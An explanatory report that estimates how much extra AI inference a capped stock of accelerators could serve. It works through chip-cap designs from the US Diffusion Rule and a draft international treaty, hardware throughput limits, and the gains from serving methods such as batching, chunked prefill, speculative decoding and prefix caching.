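# How much more AI inference a fixed stock of accelerators can serve through efficiency gains

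## How AI chips serve requests and what a cap would leave adjustable

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, and Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). AI companies use these chips for training and inference. In training, they adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. In inference, they run the finished model to answer requests, which range from a quick chatbot question to an hour of programming.

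Accelerators are expensive and specialized, and very few companies can make them, so governments can count them. A chip cap is a binding limit on how many accelerators, or how much accelerator capacity, a country may hold. The United States wrote one into its export rules in January 2025. Researchers who want an international halt to the most dangerous AI development have drafted a treaty that could lead to another cap. In both cases the main worry is training, but the same chips also do inference, so a cap on them limits inference too. At some point people and companies will want more answers than the country's chips can supply.

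How soon a cap leaves demand unmet depends partly on how well operators use the chips they have. They could keep the chips busy for more of the day, run better serving software, or switch to models that need less computation. In this report, slack means the extra inference a fixed stock of chips could serve, at acceptable quality and speed, before demand goes unmet.

### From a request to an answer

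Language models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. The chips process each request in two stages.

The first stage is prefill, in which the model processes the whole input at once. For each token, it computes intermediate results that later tokens will need, and the chip stores these in its memory as the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"). Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire text for every new token. The second stage is decode, in which the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips fetch the model's weights and the KV cache from memory, do a small amount of arithmetic, and add one entry to the cache.

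These stages strain different parts of the hardware. Prefill is heavy on arithmetic because the chips read the weights once for thousands of input tokens. Decode is heavy on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. The chips move a large amount of data to produce one token per user, and the arithmetic units are idle for much of that time.

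In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, modeled a large open model called Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. The model's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, and the rack needs a little under a millisecond to read them all. It has to read them again for every token of the answer, so reading weights alone takes nearly a second for a 1,000-token reply.

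Operators get around this by processing many users' requests together in a batch, whose size is the number of requests in it. Reading the weights takes the same time whether one user or several hundred are waiting for their next token. Each additional user adds a KV cache (about 265 megabytes for a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output) and some arithmetic, but the time spent reading the weights is shared. Batching therefore raises throughput, the number of tokens the system produces per second. In Epoch AI's calculation, throughput keeps rising up to about 870 simultaneous users per rack, where arithmetic becomes the limit. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is more typical of coding agents, throughput stops rising at only 130 users.

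Past that point, the time the rack takes to process a batch grows in proportion to the number of users, so a bigger batch only makes each user wait longer for their thousand tokens. Even below the turning point, every added user slows the others slightly. Operators therefore work to a latency target, which is the longest wait or the slowest output speed they allow for users. Epoch AI assumed that users expect at least 35 output tokens per second, or about 26 words per second. The wait before the first word appears is separate and depends mostly on prefill.

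Operators cannot fill every chip because they have to meet latency targets. Requests come in waves, so a service that promises quick replies needs to keep some capacity in reserve for the next wave. A job that can wait until morning, such as translating an archive, needs no reserve and can run in the largest batches the hardware can handle. The same chips can serve more requests if engineering improves or if users accept slower answers.

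### Two designs for a cap

The clearest example of a chip cap is the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips more or less freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. Everyone else got an allocation that capped the installed base at 790,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for the whole period from 2025 to 2027.

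TPP measures arithmetic speed, weighted by the number of bits in the numbers the chip handles. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates the allocation to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, which at 15,800 TPP each would be chips of the class of Nvidia's H100. The White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the same figure. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its allocation doubled. Once a country had used up its share, BIS would normally refuse further licenses.

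This cap allowed many more chips into a country than the headline number suggests. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips belonging to "validated end users", companies that the bureau had vetted, did not count against the country's allocation. A company with the national version of this status had its own allocation in each country, rising from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, more than six times the country's allocation. With two such companies, a country capped at 50,000 H100-equivalents could have hosted over 600,000 more.

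The cap's unit also matters, because TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, which usually limits decode. Two chips with identical TPP can therefore produce quite different numbers of tokens. Chips that an owner lost, broke or resold stopped counting toward the allocation, which left room for newer ones. Epoch AI estimates that the memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips is growing 4.1× a year and their arithmetic capacity 3.4×. A country at its TPP limit could probably have gained some inference capacity by replacing old chips with new ones. The gain would have been slower than those two rates imply, because the country would have been replacing chips, not adding them.

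The Diffusion Rule was never enforced, so it left no record of how a capped country copes. BIS announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule. An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally rescinded most of it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). One new control requires a license for chips that will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or other embargoed countries.

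The other design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, into declared facilities with inspectors. Running existing AI services, such as current versions of ChatGPT, would stay legal.

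MIRI's draft treaty would let factories go on making accelerators, provided that monitors could follow each one from fabrication to installation in a declared facility. It sets no fixed number of chips per country, but Article VI would give the treaty's governing council the option of capping total annual production at a level that would replace aging chips and allow a "modest expansion for approved applications". The cap would be meant to prevent a stockpile that a country could use to race ahead after quitting the agreement.

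Scher and colleagues also consider banning the production of new AI chips altogether, as a fallback if monitoring production or preventing smuggling proved infeasible. A ban would leave fewer chips to divert. If governments also dismantled the existing chips and the supply chain, a country that wanted to break out might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to react. But a ban would also forgo everything that new chips could have done in permitted uses. Because Scher and colleagues think tracking is feasible, they do not find the extra warning time clearly worth that loss.

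These versions of the treaty would leave very different numbers of chips for inference. A production limit with modest expansion would let the stock grow slowly. A production ban would shrink it, since AI chips typically last only a few years, although owners who couldn't replace them would presumably keep them running longer. A fixed stock lies between these two cases. The draft treaty also lets inspectors restrict how chips run, for instance by limiting their memory bandwidth or the precision of their arithmetic, which could reduce how much inference each chip serves.

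### The accounting

Without a cap, efficiency gains do not usually lead companies to buy fewer chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American one using a fraction of the computation. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* predicted that rival developers would adopt the new techniques and keep their computing budgets, using the savings for bigger models and more inference. It disagreed with commentators who had concluded that large chip fleets no longer mattered. Under a binding cap, operators can't add chips, so they must rely mostly on efficiency to serve more requests.

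One equation keeps the different kinds of gain apart:

**tasks served per year = chips × hours each chip spends serving × tokens per busy chip-hour × tasks completed per token**

A cap fixes the first factor. The hours are those, out of 8,760 in a year, that a chip spends serving requests rather than standing idle, waiting for repair or training a model. Tokens per busy chip-hour is a chip's throughput while it is serving. Tasks completed per token matters because people want a finished translation or a working program, and models differ in how many tokens they use to produce one.

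The main methods move these factors as follows.

| Method | How it works | Factor it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Filling idle hours | Operators move patient jobs to quiet times, share chips between services and fix faults sooner | Hours serving |
| Larger batches | More requests share each reading of the weights | Tokens per busy chip-hour |
| Chunked prefill | Chips process new inputs with the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle | Tokens per busy chip-hour |
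| Speculative decoding | A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass | Tokens per busy chip-hour |
| Quantization | Chips store or compute the model's numbers with fewer bits | Tokens per busy chip-hour, sometimes at the expense of tasks per token |
| Distillation | Developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one | Tokens per busy chip-hour, sometimes at the expense of tasks per token |
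| Mixture-of-experts models | The model uses only part of its parameters for each token | Tokens per busy chip-hour |
| Better models of the same size | The model needs fewer attempts or shorter answers | Tasks per token |

Quantization and distillation change the model itself, so they can reduce quality as they increase speed. Suppose a distilled model produces twice as many tokens per second but makes more mistakes, and so needs 1.5 times as many tokens to finish the average job. It would finish about 1.3 times as many jobs in the same time (2 ÷ 1.5), but a study that reports only tokens per second would show a 2× gain.

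The third factor also depends heavily on what people ask for. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, as of late 2025, could produce from 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6. This 40-fold range comes from the length of the input, which is 128,000 tokens for the low estimate and 8,000 for the high one. If a country's users moved from short questions to long coding sessions, the change could offset a large efficiency gain.

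A hypothetical country has 10,000 GB200 chips. Each spends 40% of the year serving requests, or 3,504 hours, and produces 10 million output tokens per hour of serving. At 1,000 output tokens per task, the country completes about 350 billion tasks a year. If its operators raise serving time from 40% to 60% of the year, the total rises 1.5×, to about 525 billion. If they then install better serving software that doubles the tokens per hour of serving, the total reaches about 1,050 billion. Together, the two steps triple the number of tasks (1.5 × 2 = 3) without adding any chips.

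The two steps have different limits. Busy time cannot exceed 100%, so a country that starts at 40% can gain at most 2.5× from raising it, and the need to keep capacity ready for peaks will hold the gain well below that. The hardware limits tokens per busy hour. Epoch AI estimates, from a fit to benchmark runs, that a rack using all the usual serving methods can produce 400,000 output tokens per second, or 20 million per chip-hour. The doubling in the example already reaches that limit, so an operator who started at 20 million could not repeat it with the same model and methods.

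### One-off and recurring gains

A one-off gain, such as filling idle hours, is limited and can't be repeated. A recurring gain is one that has continued year after year. The main example is better models of a given size, and Epoch AI expects small, cheap models to keep catching up quickly with today's best ones. Recurring gains matter more over a long cap because demand also grows every year. The 3× gain in the example covers only one tripling of demand.

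Some published growth rates can be mistaken for recurring inference gains. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. This trend makes inference more efficient only to the extent that developers use the training savings to make smaller models with the same ability, or models that need fewer tokens. Epoch AI finds that the world's inference capacity grows 3.4× a year with the model held fixed. That growth comes from new and better chips, which a cap is meant to slow or stop.

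Multipliers from several papers can be multiplied together if they apply to separate factors in the equation and were measured separately. Multiplying gains within one factor quickly gives wrong totals. A method that tripled throughput against simple software from 2022 may add very little to a modern system that already includes half of the same techniques, so a multiplier is meaningful only alongside its baseline.

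Chunked prefill and speculative decoding also draw on the same spare capacity, the arithmetic units that sit idle during decode. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding makes decode about 3× faster at a fixed batch size but raises overall throughput only 1.6 to 2×, because it doesn't speed up prefill.

Round numbers close to those Epoch AI calculated for a thousand users on one rack show how the overlap works. Prefill takes 1.0 second of arithmetic. Decode takes 1.4 seconds of memory reading and, during that time, 0.3 seconds of arithmetic. Run one after the other, the two stages take 2.4 seconds.

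- With chunked prefill alone, arithmetic and memory reading go on side by side, and the longer of the two sets the pace. Arithmetic adds up to 1.3 seconds and reading to 1.4, so the batch takes 1.4 seconds, a gain of 1.7×.
- With speculative decoding alone, memory reading falls to a third, about 0.47 seconds. Prefill still takes its full second, and the total is 1.47 seconds, a gain of 1.6×.
- Multiplied, these would make 2.8×. But with both switched on, the 1.3 seconds of arithmetic remain, and neither method reduces them. The actual gain is 1.85×.

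Whichever method an operator installs second appears to add less than expected. The result depends on batch size, because smaller batches leave more arithmetic capacity idle for speculative decoding to use.

Even the second and third factors can be hard to separate, because "utilization" has more than one meaning. A rack that runs all day with half-full batches is 100% utilized by time, with no room to improve, yet most of its peak arithmetic capacity may be going unused. If an analyst treats the share of peak arithmetic doing useful work as the share of time the rack is busy, credits the operator with raising it, and then adds a multiplier for larger batches, the total counts the same improvement twice.

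## What hardware limits allow in theory

Chip makers publish how many operations per second a chip can do and how fast it can read its memory. Together with a model's design, these two numbers limit how many tokens the chip can produce per busy hour, whatever software it runs. The gap between current output and that limit is the most that better serving software could add without changing the model.

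Epoch AI's May 2026 calculation for Kimi K2.6 on a 72-chip GB200 rack is a good starting point for estimating slack because it covers both stages of a request and a fairly recent model.

### The longer of two times

A rack can do arithmetic and move data at once. While it computes one layer of the model, the next layer's weights can already be on their way from memory. Epoch AI therefore assumes that a stage takes as long as the slower of the two jobs:

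**time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)**

The 72 chips together do 720 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and read 576 terabytes per second from memory, or 8 terabytes per chip. They can therefore do 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and any job with fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle while data loads. *LatentMoE* (2026), which proposes a new mixture-of-experts design, gives the same threshold for the GB200.

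Kimi K2.6 stores each weight in half a byte, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so decode for a single user performs at most four operations per byte. At that ratio, the arithmetic units would be busy about 0.3% of the time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia's move from the A100 to the H100 improved arithmetic speed more than memory bandwidth, so decode spends a larger share of its time waiting on memory.

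Batching raises the number of operations per byte. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out the batch size at which the two times are equal. The simplest case is a single chip, short inputs and a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token:

**critical batch size = bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes per second)**

*AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a catalog from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists Nvidia's B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. With those figures, the formula shows that the chip can serve about 280 users at once before adding more slows anyone down.

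Real chips reach the crossover at somewhat larger batch sizes than the formula predicts. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports timings for one operation, the final layer that scores every possible next token, on two older Nvidia chips. The predicted crossover on the A10G was at a batch size of 117, and the measured one was between 128 and 256. On the A100, the prediction was 183 and the measured crossover was between 256 and 512.

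Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches. Each token goes to only a few of the model's "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters, so each expert processes only a small share of the batch. *LatentMoE* calculates that an expert in the open model Qwen3-235B needs about 1,400 tokens at a time to keep a GB200's arithmetic units busy. Services that promise quick replies typically supply a few hundred.

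### Decode, step by step

Reading Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights at 576 terabytes per second takes 0.868 milliseconds for each token step. With 8,000 tokens of input, each user's KV cache grows from 8,000 to 8,999 tokens during the answer and averages 265 MiB (about 278 million bytes), which adds roughly 0.0005 milliseconds per user. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 of these steps. For B users, then:

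**time for 1,000 output tokens each = 868 + 0.5B milliseconds**

| Users (B) | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 868.5 ms | about 1,150 | about 1,150 |
| 100 | 918 ms | about 109,000 | about 1,090 |
| 500 | 1,118 ms | about 447,000 | about 890 |

Serving 100 users at once slows each of them by only 5%, so together they get about 95 times as many tokens as one user alone. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study of theoretical limits from Nvidia's research division, found a similar tradeoff for the smaller Llama 3 70B with 4,000 tokens of context. Letting each user's speed drop from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second raised tokens per watt nearly 30×.

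Each additional user raises throughput by less as the batch grows, because users share the weights but not their caches. At around 1,800 users, the rack would spend as long reading caches as reading weights. Decode alone could not exceed about 2 million tokens per second at this input length, however large the batch. In Epoch AI's model, data movement takes longer than arithmetic at every batch size during decode, since each additional user adds more reading time than computing time.

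The figure for one user slightly understates what the hardware can do. With few users, the rack can skip the experts that no user's token needs, which Epoch AI finds matters below about 100 users. Batches that small are irrelevant for a country trying to get the most from its chips.

### Fitting the input into the gaps

Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. Epoch AI estimates that the arithmetic for 8,000 input tokens takes about 1 millisecond per user. Moving the data takes only about 0.9 milliseconds for the whole batch, plus a negligible amount per user.

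Chunked prefill lets the two stages overlap. The serving software cuts new inputs into pieces and adds a piece to each decode step of the requests already running. Each decode step has to read the weights anyway, so the new input can use the same read.

If arithmetic and data movement overlap perfectly, only the longer of the two determines the total time. For small batches, data movement takes longer because moving the weights takes a fixed 868 milliseconds. Arithmetic time grows faster with each added user and overtakes data movement time at about 870 users. That figure is rough because Epoch AI rounds its coefficients and puts the decode arithmetic at 0.3 milliseconds per user in one place and 0.5 in another.

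The overlap is never quite perfect, because software can merge new input and running answers only in the layers where all tokens use the same weights. Attention, in which each token draws on the earlier text, uses a separate cache for every request, so the chips have to run it separately. The loss is small at 8,000 tokens of input and grows as inputs get longer.

Epoch AI calculates that the rack could produce at most 610,000 to 640,000 output tokens per second with chunked prefill and speculative decoding.

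In theory, neither the latency target nor memory capacity prevents the rack from reaching the crossover. Each user would still receive several hundred tokens per second at that point, far above the 35 that Epoch AI assumes people expect. The rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory could hold the caches of more than 40,000 users at this context length. Allowing slower answers would therefore gain very little on an ideal rack, but it gains a lot on real racks because of delays that the ideal calculation ignores.

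### Longer inputs

The crossover falls to about 130 users at 25,000 tokens of input because attention compares every token with all earlier ones. The arithmetic for the whole input therefore grows with the square of its length, while the cache grows only in proportion to the length.

Epoch AI estimates that increasing the input length from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, or about 3-fold, cuts the number of output tokens worldwide to just under a third. At 128,000 tokens, the input is 16 times as long as at 8,000, but the number of output tokens falls 40-fold.

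This early arithmetic limit is partly specific to Kimi K2.6, which uses multi-head latent attention (MLA). MLA compresses the cache but requires three to four times as much attention arithmetic. Kimi's cache takes up about 33 kilobytes per token, compared with about 330 for Llama 3 70B, an older design from Meta. A factor of two in that tenfold difference comes from storing numbers in 8 bits rather than Llama's 16.

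For a model like Llama, memory is the bottleneck at almost any realistic context length. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the context length at which reading the caches takes as long as reading the weights. For Llama 3 70B, that length is 13,400 tokens with 32 users and 1,700 with 256. Memory capacity also limits how many requests fit at once. A single B200 that holds the model at 16 bits has room for 159,000 tokens of cache, or about 17 requests of 9,000 tokens each.

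*SLIM* (2026), an analysis of serving at large batch sizes, cites several studies that also attribute the throughput plateau to memory, specifically to moving KV caches, but it describes the causes as poorly understood. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) helps explain the disagreement. Mixture-of-experts weights reduce the maximum batch size by taking up memory that caches could have used, while MLA's small caches increase it. As a result, two models of similar ability can hit quite different limits on the same chip.

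Epoch AI is not entirely consistent on this point either. In its derivation, arithmetic grows faster than data movement as inputs get longer, but its discussion of future growth describes long-context requests as "more deeply memory-bound". The direction of the effect on capacity is clear in both accounts, but it is less clear which resource a country would run out of first. This matters if a cap counts only arithmetic.

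### Correcting the ideal rack

No rack reaches its published specifications. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture, from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of serving tests. The uncorrected model overestimated performance by 5× on average, and by less for the runs with the highest throughput. Three corrections gave the best fit:

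- The chips achieved 65% of their stated arithmetic speed.
- They achieved 30% of their stated memory bandwidth.
- Each decode step took an extra 5 milliseconds, regardless of the number of users.

With these corrections, the rack's output falls from 640,000 to about 400,000 tokens per second.

The corrections lower the limit much more for fast service to a few users than for cheap service to many. For one user, reading the weights at 30% of the stated bandwidth takes 2.9 milliseconds, and the fixed 5-millisecond delay brings the step to 7.9 milliseconds. This reduces the theoretical 1,150 tokens per second to about 130. A service that needs only 35 tokens per second per user has nearly 29 milliseconds for each step, even without speculative decoding, and can spread the delay over hundreds of users.

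Epoch AI did not model the traffic between chips, so time spent on that traffic appears in the fit as lost memory bandwidth. The 30% therefore does not mean that memory sits idle 70% of the time. A single operation on a single chip can come close to the specified bandwidth. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* reports 82 to 99% of it on an A100 with a batch size of one. Most of the loss must therefore arise between operations and between chips.

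### Waiting on the network

Two other calculations from 2025 include the network between chips. When many chips share a model, they combine their partial results several times in every layer, waiting for one another each time. Erdil estimates that the wait grows with the square root of the number of chips. More chips read the weights faster but wait longer, so beyond a certain number, adding chips makes answers slower.

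The two calculations assume very different delays. For a model with 80 layers spread over 72 chips, Erdil's formula gives about 4.8 milliseconds of waiting per token. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer at 1.5 microseconds each, which comes to 0.36 milliseconds. They took the 1.5-microsecond figure from some of the fastest chip-to-chip links demonstrated. Erdil started from about 1 microsecond per hop in Nvidia's communication software and assumed messages travel around a ring of chips. Epoch AI's fitted value of 5 milliseconds is close to Erdil's estimate, but the match may be luck because the fitted value also covers other delays and a different kind of model.

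| Calculation | Stages covered | Limits included | Main simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Prefill and decode | Arithmetic and memory bandwidth, then three fitted corrections | Single requests of fixed length |
| Erdil, simple version | Decode | Arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network delay | Dense model, short inputs, unlimited network bandwidth |
| Davies and colleagues | Decode | Arithmetic, memory bandwidth and capacity, network delay | Data always arrives in time, no software overhead |

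Leaving out prefill raises the ceiling. Davies and colleagues calculate that 128 chips could produce 1.5 million tokens per second from DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, at 4,000 tokens of context. That is about 11,700 per chip, against 8,900 in Epoch AI's uncorrected model, even though the hypothetical chip Davies and colleagues use has half the memory bandwidth of a GB200. Their calculation also gives each user only 17 tokens per second, half the speed Epoch AI requires. At 128,000 tokens of context, their total drops to 112,000 tokens per second.

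*Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) makes the more pessimistic assumption that communication and computation never overlap, so it adds their times together. How much they overlap in practice depends on the software. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) describes a program for 72-chip Nvidia racks that overlaps much of the traffic between chips with computation, or removes it.

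Erdil also compared his model with the fastest commercial services running Llama 3 on Nvidia chips in 2024, and found them within a factor of two of the highest speed he thought possible. He calculated that the fastest possible service uses only about three times as much chip time per token as the cheapest, provided there are enough requests to fill the critical batch even at top speed. Much larger savings from slowing down suggest that the fast service was running half-empty batches.

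### What is left for software

If a rack already produced 400,000 tokens per second, perfect software would multiply its output by 1.6, to 640,000. Jobs limited mainly by memory bandwidth could in theory gain more, up to 3.3× if the rack reached its full bandwidth.

Some of this is out of reach on a fixed stock of chips. Large matrix calculations rarely reach a chip's stated arithmetic speed, and signals take time to cross the installed network. The chip's design also limits how much of its bandwidth software can use. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, tested Amazon's Trainium3 and found that it reaches its peak memory bandwidth even when it moves data in small pieces. They say this is impossible on Nvidia's GPUs, so a country that already has Nvidia chips couldn't gain this advantage through a software update.

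Better software can reduce other losses. An eight-chip B200 server could in theory generate about 3,047 tokens per second for a single user of the model GLM-5, but SemiAnalysis reports that GPUs fall far short of this. It attributes the gap to the many small programs, called kernels, that a GPU starts and synchronizes one after another for every token. Engineers can merge kernels, but this takes a lot of work for each model and chip.

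Actual racks may have more room to improve than the 1.6× suggests. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, with data up to August 2026, lists 4,594 tokens per second for each GB200 when every user gets 50 tokens per second. That count appears to include input tokens, since SemiAnalysis converts it directly into a price per million total tokens. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, a ninth of the total is output, which is about 37,000 output tokens per second for a rack of 72 chips. Another SemiAnalysis comparison, which pools three versions of Kimi K2, lists 8,980 tokens per second per chip at 64 tokens per second per user. If that count also includes input tokens in the same ratio, a rack produces about 72,000 output tokens per second.

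Epoch AI's corrected figure is roughly 6 to 11 times higher than these measurements. Its slower target of 35 tokens per second explains some of the difference, and speculative decoding may explain more if the measured runs didn't use it. The 400,000 figure is also an extrapolation, because the largest Kimi runs used for the calibration had far fewer chips than a full rack. InferenceX uses community serving software, which may be worse than what the largest AI companies run in-house. The 400,000 is probably best read as what excellent software could reach, and it is uncertain how much of the remaining gap operators can close.

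In the same tests on real hardware, serving each user faster greatly reduced total throughput. When SemiAnalysis lowered the speed per user from 141 to 64 tokens per second, each GB200's throughput rose 12×, from 733 to 8,980 tokens per second, as the number of simultaneous users went from about 27 to about 1,200. A government rationing chips could gain more by discouraging very fast service than by closing the whole 1.6× gap.

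How much an operator can gain also depends on where it starts. The cloud company Modal tuned its own Kimi K2.6 service for coding agents. *How to serve trillions of tokens for trillion-parameter coding agents* (Cai, Frye and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gave each copy of the model 5.6× the total throughput and 2.8× the speed per user. Modal sells this service and chose the starting point itself, so these multipliers are weak evidence of how much operators who have already done the same work could gain.

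### What the calculations leave out

All these ceilings assume that a full batch of requests is always waiting and that every chip is always working. In practice, a rack that could serve 870 users may have only 50 at four in the morning, and faults, repairs and software updates take chips out of service. The ceilings are therefore too high as estimates of what a country's accelerators can serve over a year.

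Treating each request as a single exchange makes the estimate too low for coding agents. An agent sends the same text back to the model many times, adding a little at each turn. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and services, notes that an agent's outputs are often only a few hundred tokens. If the operator keeps the KV cache between turns, the chips have to process only the new part of the input. Epoch AI's calculation counts the full input every time, so the steep losses it shows at 128,000 tokens are probably too large for long sessions. SemiAnalysis describes operators moving saved caches from the accelerators' memory to ordinary server memory or disks, which works only if they can bring them back quickly.

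Epoch AI has since built a broader index of chip performance that adds memory and communication between chips to arithmetic speed (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to chip sales and found that capacity for agents grew 4.6× in a year in which arithmetic capacity grew 2.6×. That growth came from new chips. A country at the limit of an arithmetic-based cap could install them only by replacing chips it already had.

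Outsiders can't do this calculation properly for the leading closed models because their designs are secret, but prices allow a rough estimate. In May 2026, OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If chip time per token is proportional to cost, a rack would produce roughly a quarter as many tokens from GPT-5.5 as from K2.6.

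## Experiments on serving methods that keep the model unchanged

Operators can raise a chip's output by changing the serving software, which controls which requests run together, where their data is stored and how many tokens the chip generates each time it reads the model's weights. These changes don't alter the model's weights or precision, so in principle the answers stay the same.

In practice the text can differ, because chips round numbers slightly differently when software groups the arithmetic differently, and one changed word early in an answer can alter everything after it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the attention routine and got different text on 39 to 55% of prompts. Different text is not necessarily worse, but Verma also cites a comparison of five serving programs in which the same reasoning model's score on a school math test varied by 16.6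 percentage points, partly because of default settings that operators could correct. Operators who switch software should therefore retest the model's answers before counting extra tokens as extra work.

### Continuous batching and paged memory

Early language model servers collected requests into a batch and ran it until the longest answer was complete. Suppose seven of eight answers take 100 tokens and the eighth takes 1,000. Seven of the eight places in the batch are then empty for the last 900 steps, and the batch produces 1,700 tokens in the time it could have produced 8,000.

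Continuous batching gives the next waiting request a place in the batch as soon as an answer ends. If requests are always waiting, all eight places stay full and the server produces 4.7× as many tokens in the same number of steps. Yu, Jeong and colleagues introduced the method in *Orca* (2022). With a 175-billion-parameter model on Nvidia A100s, they measured 36.9× the throughput of Nvidia's FasterTransformer software at the same latency.

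Paged memory fits more requests into a batch by dividing the KV cache into small blocks and assigning them as the text grows. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Speculative Decoding* that the KV cache of Llama 3.1 8B takes up 128 KiB per token. A server that reserves its maximum of 8,192 tokens for every request therefore sets aside 1 GiB each time. The average answer in their chat test was about 740 tokens, which needs only 92 MiB plus space for the prompt. Kwon, Li and colleagues, who introduced paged memory in 2023 with the open-source serving program vLLM, measured 2 to 4× the throughput of FasterTransformer and Orca at the same latency, also on A100s.

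Very few operators can still get these gains, because vLLM now applies continuous batching, its cache management and chunked prefill by default. Only an operator running 2022 software would see multipliers close to these. Liu and colleagues left all three features on to approximate real serving conditions.

### Reusing cached prefixes

Coding agents resend almost the whole session at every turn, so prefix caching, which keeps the KV cache of text already sent, saves them a lot of prefill. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, built a SemiAnalysis benchmark from 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the runs with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. More than 95% of the input can come from the cache.

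At a 95% cache hit rate, the chips prefill only 4,400 tokens of an 88,000-token request. A 90% hit rate doubles that to 8,800. Reuse doesn't directly speed up decode, because the chips still have to read the whole cache for every output token.

The saved caches take up memory that running requests also need. With 384 sessions running at once on eight Nvidia B300 chips, 91% of the input was already cached in accelerator memory. The B200 has two-thirds as much memory per chip. With 196 sessions on eight B200s, 73% of the input was cached in accelerator memory and nearly another 20% in the server's ordinary memory.

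Fetching a cache from ordinary memory is slower than reading it from the accelerator's own memory but much faster than recomputing it. AMD's serving software reloads a 32,000-token prefix in about 0.32 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds to process it again. Quilici and colleagues report that when DeepSeek-V4 sessions no longer fit in accelerator memory, vLLM produced 81.7% more output tokens per second by moving caches to ordinary memory than by recomputing them, with 46.6% lower average latency. This method is particularly useful under a cap on accelerators, because operators could still buy more ordinary memory. Ideally, they would have 1.5 to 3 times as much of it as the accelerator memory used for caches.

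Prefix caching is already standard, but in 2026 many installations still reused much less of their input than they could. On one AgentX test, AMD's software reused only 5.6% of the input because it found matching prefixes but discarded most of them when a small piece of each was missing. After engineers fixed this, it reused 96.45%, which cut the prefill work about 27-fold. In another test, on Nvidia GB200s, four chips each kept a private quarter of the cache, and sessions often went to a chip that didn't hold their prefix. The chips reused 28.8% of the input when 96% was possible.

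A serving method can also seem fast while producing wrong answers, and a benchmark that counts only tokens per second would not detect the errors. In a test that hid 128 facts in a shared 127,500-token text, one version of the serving program SGLang retrieved only two because it had put cached data in the wrong places. The corrected version retrieved all 128.

### Separate chips for prefill and decode

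When the same chips handle both stages, a long new input can hold up answers already in progress. *DualScale* (2026) describes the resulting pauses between tokens. Chunked prefill shortens them, but the operator still has to choose one way of dividing the model across chips to suit both stages. Alternatively, one pool of chips can process inputs and send the KV caches to a second pool, which produces the answers. Each pool can then use its own batch size and divide the model differently.

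Separation gives up the main advantage of chunked prefill, because no new inputs reach the decode pool to fill its idle arithmetic units. The two methods are alternatives, so an analyst can't multiply their gains.

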